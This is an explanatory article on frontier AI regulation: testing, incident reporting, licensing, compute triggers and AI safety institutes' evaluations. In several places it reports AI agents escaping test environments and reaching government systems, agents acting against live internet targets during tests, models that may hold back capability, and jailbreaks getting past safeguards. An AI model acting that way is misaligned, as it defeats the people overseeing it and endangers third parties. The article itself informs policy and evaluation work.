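# Mandatory testing, incident reporting and licensing of frontier AI models, and the role of AI safety institutes

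## Frontier models, the three instruments and the safety institutes

Frontier AI regulation is the law and government practice that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models, rather than with particular uses of AI such as hiring software or driverless cars. Governments have three main instruments. They can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to report serious incidents, or to hold a license. Many governments also run an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises ministers. As of December 2026, the European Union and three US states have written testing and reporting duties into law, but none of them requires a license.

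### What the rules cover and what they guard against

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks.

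The word "could" matters because a regulator has to decide whom the rules cover before anyone knows what a new model can do. The definition therefore takes in models that push past the current state of the art, whether or not they turn out to be dangerous. It leaves out narrow systems, even plainly dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, which Anderljung and colleagues thought other laws should handle. They also admitted that their definition was too loose for a statute. For a more precise definition, legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold.

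The oldest worry about frontier models is that they might help people make weapons. A model might let someone without training design and make a biological or chemical agent, or find and exploit software flaws at a scale no human team could match. The cyber risk is hard to regulate because defenders use the same capability, so a simple ban would also block their work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two British government pilots used AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in the state's own systems.

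Loss of control is a different kind of harm, because no human needs to intend it. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, on potential future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight ...". By November 2026, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

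Another concern is automated AI research, in which models build their successors. Capabilities might improve too fast for testers to keep up. The work also happens inside the company before any release, so rules that apply only from release don't cover it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the comparison has no separate category for this harm. All the US state bills it compares cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

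### Testing, reporting and licensing

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished training a model, L4, and wants to release it on June 1.

Under a testing requirement, Larkfield must test L4 for dangerous capabilities before that date. It might measure how much the model helps a biology student plan the production of a toxin, and whether the model can break into a practice network. If L4 turns out to help a lot with the toxin, Larkfield can add a filter that blocks such questions, write up the result and release the model on June 1 as planned. Depending on the law's wording, the government may get a published summary, a confidential file or the right to run its own tests. A testing requirement alone gives officials no say over the release date, even if they think the filter is weak.

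Incident reporting applies after something has gone wrong. On August 10 a Larkfield engineer discovers that an outsider has copied L4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the law treats such a theft as a critical safety incident (definitions vary), Larkfield must tell an authority by a deadline. Fifteen days is typical in the US state bills, which would give the company until August 25. The authority can then warn other developers, alert the police and, over the years, build a record of how models fail. It can't get the weights back, and it learns only about incidents that Larkfield has noticed.

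Testing and reporting rules let Larkfield release L4 on June 1 if officials say nothing, but licensing requires an authority's permission first, whatever the company's tests showed. The authority can refuse, or attach conditions such as a stronger filter or access for vetted customers only, and it can withdraw the license after the August theft. Licensing is therefore the strongest of the three instruments, but mistakes in running it also do the most harm, since a slow office delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. A government can also require a license earlier, for training or for internal deployment, which is Larkfield's own use of L4. If only release required a license, the company could use L4 internally for months before June.

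Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models need their own rules, and each bears on a different part of Larkfield's story. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a reason to require testing. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, which is a reason to require reports from then on. Models also spread quickly, through theft or because the developer publishes the weights, and neither testing nor reporting can undo the spread. Its speed is the best argument for requiring developers to get permission first.

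### The safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit. The US Department of Commerce announced a US institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The two institutes later signed a memorandum of understanding and began organising joint tests.

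Britain's AI Security Institute wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* after its first year. It describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its staff test a model with automated question sets, give it tools and hacking puzzles to solve, have experts in biology or security probe it, and compare how well people do dangerous-looking tasks with and without its help. They look at misuse, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of the developer's safeguards. But the institute also judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a model as safe, which is a difficulty for licensing because someone has to approve the model.

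Neither institute began with any power to compel access to models or stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the British institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state's assessment of a model differs from the company's. In the Larkfield story, the institute could have tested L4 only if Larkfield had handed it over. It could then have told the company that the filter was weak, but Larkfield could still have released the model.

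Voluntary cooperation has nonetheless achieved a fair amount. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. They also warn that the access this work depends on has come under threat. Whether institutes should therefore gain legal powers is disputed.

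The British and US institutes both changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on February 14, and the government said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, not on bias or free speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a brief to act as industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. CSIS sees the new names as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. Testing continued, and by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release.

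The EU AI Office is a different sort of body from the safety institutes, though people often group them together. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Office can extend these duties to a smaller model by designating it. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. If Larkfield sold L4 in Europe, it would have to cooperate.

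### From a white paper to law

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks in 2023: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a mechanism to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for ensuring compliance, and a supervisory authority with power to punish breaches was another. They were tentative about licensing and warned of both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. They also sketched a first set of standards, under which developers would assess risks before deployment, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to deploy, and reassess when new information arrives.

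Licensing was a respectable position in the industry at the time, and OpenAI openly argued for it that year, but the commitments developers signed were voluntary. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading companies promised to write and publish safety frameworks, which set out their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks.

California's legislature tried to go much further. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and operators of large computing clusters, though it would not have required a license. CSIS reports that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models "could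 give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Read literally, that argument calls for a broader law. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is lighter. It reserves its main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and has no shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. Legislators put outside evaluation, one of the four standards in the 2023 paper, into the California and New York bills and then removed it. Only Illinois made it compulsory.

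*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, defends this style of law, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to CSIS, the bills with heavy requirements failed, and the ones that mirrored existing industry practice passed. Making voluntary commitments legally binding is still useful when companies keep them poorly. On one scorecard that CSIS cites, Anthropic received a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments, and the other leading developers received a C or worse.

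US policy changed direction in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software flaws on its own, and the White House, which had firmly opposed regulation, began to consider government review of models before release. The order it issued in June was voluntary. That same month, the government used its existing export-control powers to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. Bills that would require federal approval before release followed late in the year.

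Britain has also acted, but has gone less far. In *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, Howse (2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a measure to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, to be followed by consultation and secondary legislation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Both accounts can be right, because much depends on the secondary legislation.

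Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else, possibly other regulation, must explain the UK delays. This weakens the figures as evidence against the clause. Britain also lacks a settled system for reporting incidents, which is not unusual. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

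The table gives the position in December 2026. "Binding" marks an enacted legal duty, including one whose start date still lies ahead.

| Jurisdiction | Testing | Reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Binding: developer evaluates its model, in-house or through outsiders | Binding: 2 to 15 days by severity, under a voluntary code of practice that fills in the Act | None |
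| California (SB 53) | Binding: developer assesses risks; outside evaluator optional | Binding: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Binding: developer assesses risks; outside evaluator optional | Binding: 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Binding: risk assessment plus a compulsory outside evaluator | Binding: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
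| US federal government | Voluntary: June 2026 order and CAISI agreements | No general duty | Bills only; export controls used against two models in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary: AI Security Institute tests with developers' consent | Bill only: October 2026 amendment, details to follow | None; ministers exploring powers to restrict access |

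## Which developers and models are covered

A duty to test or report applies to Larkfield only if the company or its model meets a trigger, the condition in a law that decides whom it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, explains that triggers are hard to set because most risks rise gradually, but a threshold has to fall at one point. So legislators look for something that officials can measure and that tracks danger reasonably well. They have tried training compute, company revenue, spending on AI development and measured capability.

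### The four triggers

Laws usually start with training compute to decide which models are covered. In the EU, basic documentation and copyright duties begin at 10^23 operations, and heavier duties, such as evaluation and incident reporting, at 10^25. The laws of California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26. That threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, as Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

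*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, sets out the case for using training compute to decide which models are covered. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Officials can define and measure compute fairly easily, and large training runs cost so much that a compute threshold automatically excludes small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can anticipate large runs by tracking the resources they need, but also thinks that progress is ceasing to depend on the size of the initial training run.

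Whether a developer has the heavier duties usually depends on its revenue. New York and Illinois use the same $500 million threshold as SB 53. The venture capital firm a16z argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that a model's cost is hard to establish when several companies train it in turn. That is a fair point, but revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a House discussion draft of June 2026 would have imposed frontier duties only on developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory funded by investors, with revenue below that threshold, could have trained the world's most capable model without having any of those duties.

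A test based on spending can apply to a developer before it sells anything. A pending Michigan bill would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold is aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

Measured capability is closest to what legislators worry about. The EU uses it to correct its compute threshold. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the AI Office can designate models below the threshold. Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have CAISI write and update a definition based on capability.

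Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers will have a reason not to look for one. The EU's version reduces this problem because it covers models based on compute, whether or not anyone looks for dangerous abilities. But a developer that wants its model excluded still has a reason to put little effort into testing.

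### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would sort developers into three tiers based on compute, revenue and spending.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
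| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, both over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

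The duties are cumulative, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, so a company in the top tier must meet every duty in the table. A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid a tier by splitting the company.

The bill's lowest tier has no revenue minimum, which closes the worst gap in the June draft. But developers enter the upper tiers only if they meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory that spends $3 billion of investors' money and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, so it would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

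A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could lower the thresholds.

### Counting the operations in one model

For an ordinary training run there is a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

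Suppose L4 has 2×10^11 active parameters and Larkfield trains it on 3×10^13 tokens. Then

6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations.

That is well over the EU's threshold and about a third of the American one. Larkfield then puts another 7×10^25 operations into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This brings the total to 1.06×10^26. The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so L4 would exceed its threshold by 6% and qualify as a frontier model.

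With a margin that thin, the accounting rules matter a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed experiments, or the computing it used to generate artificial training data. If Larkfield used 10^25 operations on an abandoned run and may leave them out, the total drops to 9.6×10^25 and L4 is no longer covered. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing used on the project, including dead ends, to close this kind of loophole.

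CSET is right that compute is easier to verify than most things about a model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no regime has an independent technical means to verify it. Even under a clear rule, officials would have to trust Larkfield's compute figure of 9.6×10^25.

### How the compute line fails

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, and at that rate it takes about 20 months to cross the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. There were probably more than three above 10^26, since Epoch works from estimates and its count included none from Anthropic or Google. Maldonado notes that Epoch projects about 30 notable models above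 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be far behind the frontier by then.

The same threshold also misses capable models, which is the more worrying failure. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer training operations. Developers can also get more from a trained model by using more inference compute, the computing spent on answering each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. None of the thresholds it surveys counts inference compute.

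A threshold could count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms as a rough measure of capability. That would track performance better, but it's awkward as a legal trigger. Customers can run a model with more inference compute after its release, so the score isn't settled when the developer needs to know whether the law applies.

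A developer can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability. If Larkfield distilled L4 into a model with 2×10^10 parameters, using 10^13 tokens, the run would take 1.2×10^24 operations. That is below both the EU's upper threshold and the American one, unless the law also counts the compute used to train L4. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS suspects they realized that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold looks like the better solution, provided the AI Office finds out about the model.

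Suppose that Larkfield publishes L4's weights after the first stage of training, at 3.6×10^25 operations, and another company, Brightwater, does the reinforcement learning. Neither company has performed 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds the original run to the later work, which suggests that Brightwater has trained a frontier model. But that reading could also cover a startup that spends a weekend fine-tuning a published model already above the threshold. Counting only a company's own work would exclude both the startup and Brightwater. The bill doesn't make clear which reading applies. The EU places light transparency duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

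The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights counts as deployment. If Larkfield had previously offered the finished L4 only as an online service, publishing its weights could also count as a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Larkfield would have to issue a new transparency report. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write criteria for which changes qualify, whereas California and New York leave developers to set their own.

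Covering the publisher has a limited effect, though, because someone who downloads L4 can remove its safeguards and Larkfield may never find out. For open-weight models, most of the benefit of a duty therefore comes from what the developer must do before publication.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should target companies rather than models. They would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That threshold is much higher than the one in the FRONTIER Act's second tier, where $1 billion over three years is enough.

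Their best argument is that some of the worst dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that lets a rival state build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Regulating individual models also requires defining when a model is new, which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on new dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using.

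They compare this with financial regulation, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because its maker gets careless, so regulating drugs individually works better.

Companies could try to evade a spending test by dividing their costs among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that with so few frontier companies the attempt would be obvious. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. If a $6 million model can help someone make a biological weapon, a billion-dollar spending threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and admit they have no very good answer to it, but they maintain that the biggest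 developers would still need rules of their own.

A company trigger seems to suit risks that arise inside the largest laboratories, but something like EU designation is still necessary for a dangerous model from anywhere else. The FRONTIER Act uses training compute to determine which developers are covered and company size to determine how heavy their duties are. A developer would have no duties under the Act's three tiers until it began training a model with more than 10^26 operations, however much it spent.

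### When the duties begin

A law can impose duties when a developer starts training a model, deploys it internally or releases it. Release is the easiest of these to identify because it is public, but it may come rather late.

If Larkfield finishes L4 in mid-January and releases it on June 1, it can use the model internally for four and a half months before the public gets it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. A model inside the company may also have access to private code and permission to launch training runs, which no outside customer would get. L4 could write much of the code for L5 before officials had read anything about L4. The escapes from test environments that the House of Commons committee listed also show that a model can harm outsiders before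 its release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, has a gap for models that developers keep in-house. Kwon and Casper found that the bill would let the Department of Energy request code and model weights from any covered developer, but its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also need to know that a secret model existed before they could ask for it.

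California and New York handle internal use better. Large developers must send officials quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and must review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and a model that staff fine-tune every day can change a great deal between summaries.

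*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. Kwon and Casper think it mostly does, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". But they note that the detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due only when the developer places the model on the market.

Starting duties at training would close more of the gap, since theft or loss of control can happen before a model is finished. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this with its registration requirement. After a grace period, a large developer could not develop a frontier model without a current statement on file. Requiring full testing at that stage would make less sense because there is little to test yet. Kwon and Casper also warn that rules that extend too far into development could burden legitimate research. Internal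 deployment is probably the best point for the main assessment, if legislators can define it by something concrete, such as whether the model has permission to change the company's code or launch training runs.

Interest in the period before a model's release grew over the summer of 2026. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As introduced, the bill already covers internal use in the two upper tiers, and its emergency orders could apply to internal use by any frontier developer. The laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would have far fewer duties. If it kept its strongest model in-house, it would owe no transparency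 report or quarterly summary, and officials would normally hear from it only after a critical safety incident.

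## Testing a model before release

Once a law covers a developer, someone has to test its model. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended practice network, without human help, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

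### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a practice network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The testers did not plant a weak path for models to find, as they had on earlier ranges.

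The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its defences, which include separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts, a dedicated computer for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Each model started without a password on a machine that had hacking tools and a connection to the network. The testers told it only that it had to gain control of the research computers by recovering the scrambled form of their main administrator's password.

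GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

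The conditions favored the attacker in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do, as the technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), points out. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team responded to the attack. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation. They had also accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

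The router error probably matters most because it removed a whole stage of the attack, so the result is better evidence about an intruder who already has a foothold than about one starting from outside. But other conditions held the models back. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could each have improved their performance.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published the result afterwards. Its staff had a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI, which rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, launched it within about a week. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September 3 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). The test could have affected the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra only through what the institute told OpenAI privately in those few days. The publication in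 December served as a warning to defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it told organisations that frontier models have changed the risks they face.

### From the access agreement to the report

A hacking exercise is one part of a full government test. Suppose Larkfield lets the institute test L4 before its release on June 1. The steps below follow the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, with newer figures where they exist.

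The institute and Larkfield first agree on who may see what. The institute wants a promise that Larkfield won't log the test questions, because a company that kept them could train its next model on the answers. Without that promise, the testers would have to hold back their most sensitive questions or assume they couldn't reuse them. Larkfield wants its trade secrets protected, so the institute limits each exercise to a named list of staff and uses code names for the company and the test. Before the model arrives, the testers also write down their methods and draft much of the report, which they call preregistration. This saves days later and makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

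Larkfield then hands over the model, ideally in two versions. One has the safeguards that customers will get, and the other is helpful-only. Without the helpful-only version, if L4 refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is refusing because of its safety training.

The version tested should also be close to the final one. The institute tested two checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier range called The Last Ones. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer in 6. Testers can gain time by using an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody has settled how similar it must be to the final one.

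What testers can do depends largely on how many days they get. The institute planned its work in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, manual work takes another one to two weeks, and full tests by outside experts take several weeks. The EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Yet *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time testers can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. To give testers 20 business days with L4, Larkfield would have to hand it over in early May. It finished the model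 in mid-January, so it would have little basis for calling that impractical.

Testing begins with automated question sets. L4 might answer hundreds of questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, and a second model grades the answers against criteria that experts wrote. Human experts check a sample of the grades. The method is cheap and covers many topics, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from it alone. The results are more precise if Larkfield shares the probability that L4 assigned to each possible next word. Otherwise, the testers have to ask the same question many times to see how often L4 gets it right.

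Expert red-teaming is slower. Specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model, either by working through the steps of a particular crime or by pursuing an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money. They usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Red-teamers want to read L4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If Larkfield hides this reasoning, they may mistake a model that is holding back for one that lacks the knowledge.

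For tasks that L4 performs as an agent, the testers add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. In short tasks, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a "flag", in a computer system. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The Last Ones is a much longer task, which AISI describes as a 32-step attack on about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

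Testers can bring out more of L4's full capability if they are allowed to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the kind of task being tested. Otherwise, they have to rely on prompts and scaffolding. They also need secure containment, because AISI found that agents had acted against real targets on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise.

Next, the testers switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer what it should refuse. In its own tests of this kind, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8.5% still got through. If 20 attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. With several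 layers of protection, testers want to see how the filters respond as well as what the model says. Otherwise they can't tell which layer stopped them, or whether a small change to the request would have worked.

Finally, the institute reports to Larkfield before June 1. A useful report describes the successful attacks in enough detail for the company to fix the weaknesses they exploited, and arrives early enough to leave time to test the fixes.

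### Levels of model access

Charnock and colleagues sort the access that testers receive into three levels.

| Access | What testers can do | What they gain | Risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Put questions and read answers; sometimes read the reasoning, use a helpful-only version or switch filters off | They find plain dangers and jailbreaks, but results depend heavily on their prompts | Low |
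| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune on their own data | They find abilities that ordinary prompting misses | Testers could work out parts of the model's design |
| White-box | See and change all the internal activity, and control how fine-tuning works | They get the most accurate picture, including behavior that no prompt brought out | Highest: design secrets or even weights could leak |

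The institute lists fine-tuning among its needs, so it needs grey-box access under this scheme. Some developers give no access before release, which is below all three levels. Testers must then wait for the public product, whose safeguards hide what the model can do and whose usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result.

Companies have good reason to worry about deeper access, since a tester with a helpful-only model has something others would like to steal. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk by letting testers work on site, or through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the company's own servers. That seems right for a handful of government testers, but it would be harder to sustain with dozens of private firms.

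### What a result can support

GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 runs against Zero Energy is fairly easy to interpret. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning every run, so the testers can be confident that it usually beats this network under these conditions. But the runs tested only one network, and it differs from most companies' networks because it is small and has no cloud services or real users making mistakes.

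AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it either develops working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second, though the router error weakens it somewhat. It can't establish the first, because the institute tested only one system, which was simulated.

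In September the private testing company Irregular had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The difference between the two testers' findings may be due to the router error, a larger budget, or different definitions of "hardened". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored similarly on Irregular's simpler network tasks, at 100% and 94%, whereas on Zero Energy GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero.

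Failures are much harder to interpret. Suppose that L4 attempts a dangerous task 60 times, independently, and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^60

The chance of 60 failures in 60 attempts falls to 5% when the true success rate, p, is about 4.9%. Any lower rate would produce 60 failures more than 5% of the time, so the test can't exclude it at the usual 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n after n failures and no successes, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

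A 5% success rate is substantial for an attacker who can try again. Fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time, and would cost $8,400 at $168 each, the median cost on Zero Energy. To bring the limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row, or roughly $50,000 of model usage at the same price. A government could easily afford that, but fitting 300 runs of 15 hours each into a four-day window would require the developer to provide enough capacity to run many of them at once.

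Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. The newer copy of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one in 3 of 10. If the two were equally good, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer copy would still do at least this well about 18% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but ten attempts with each copy are too few to establish it.

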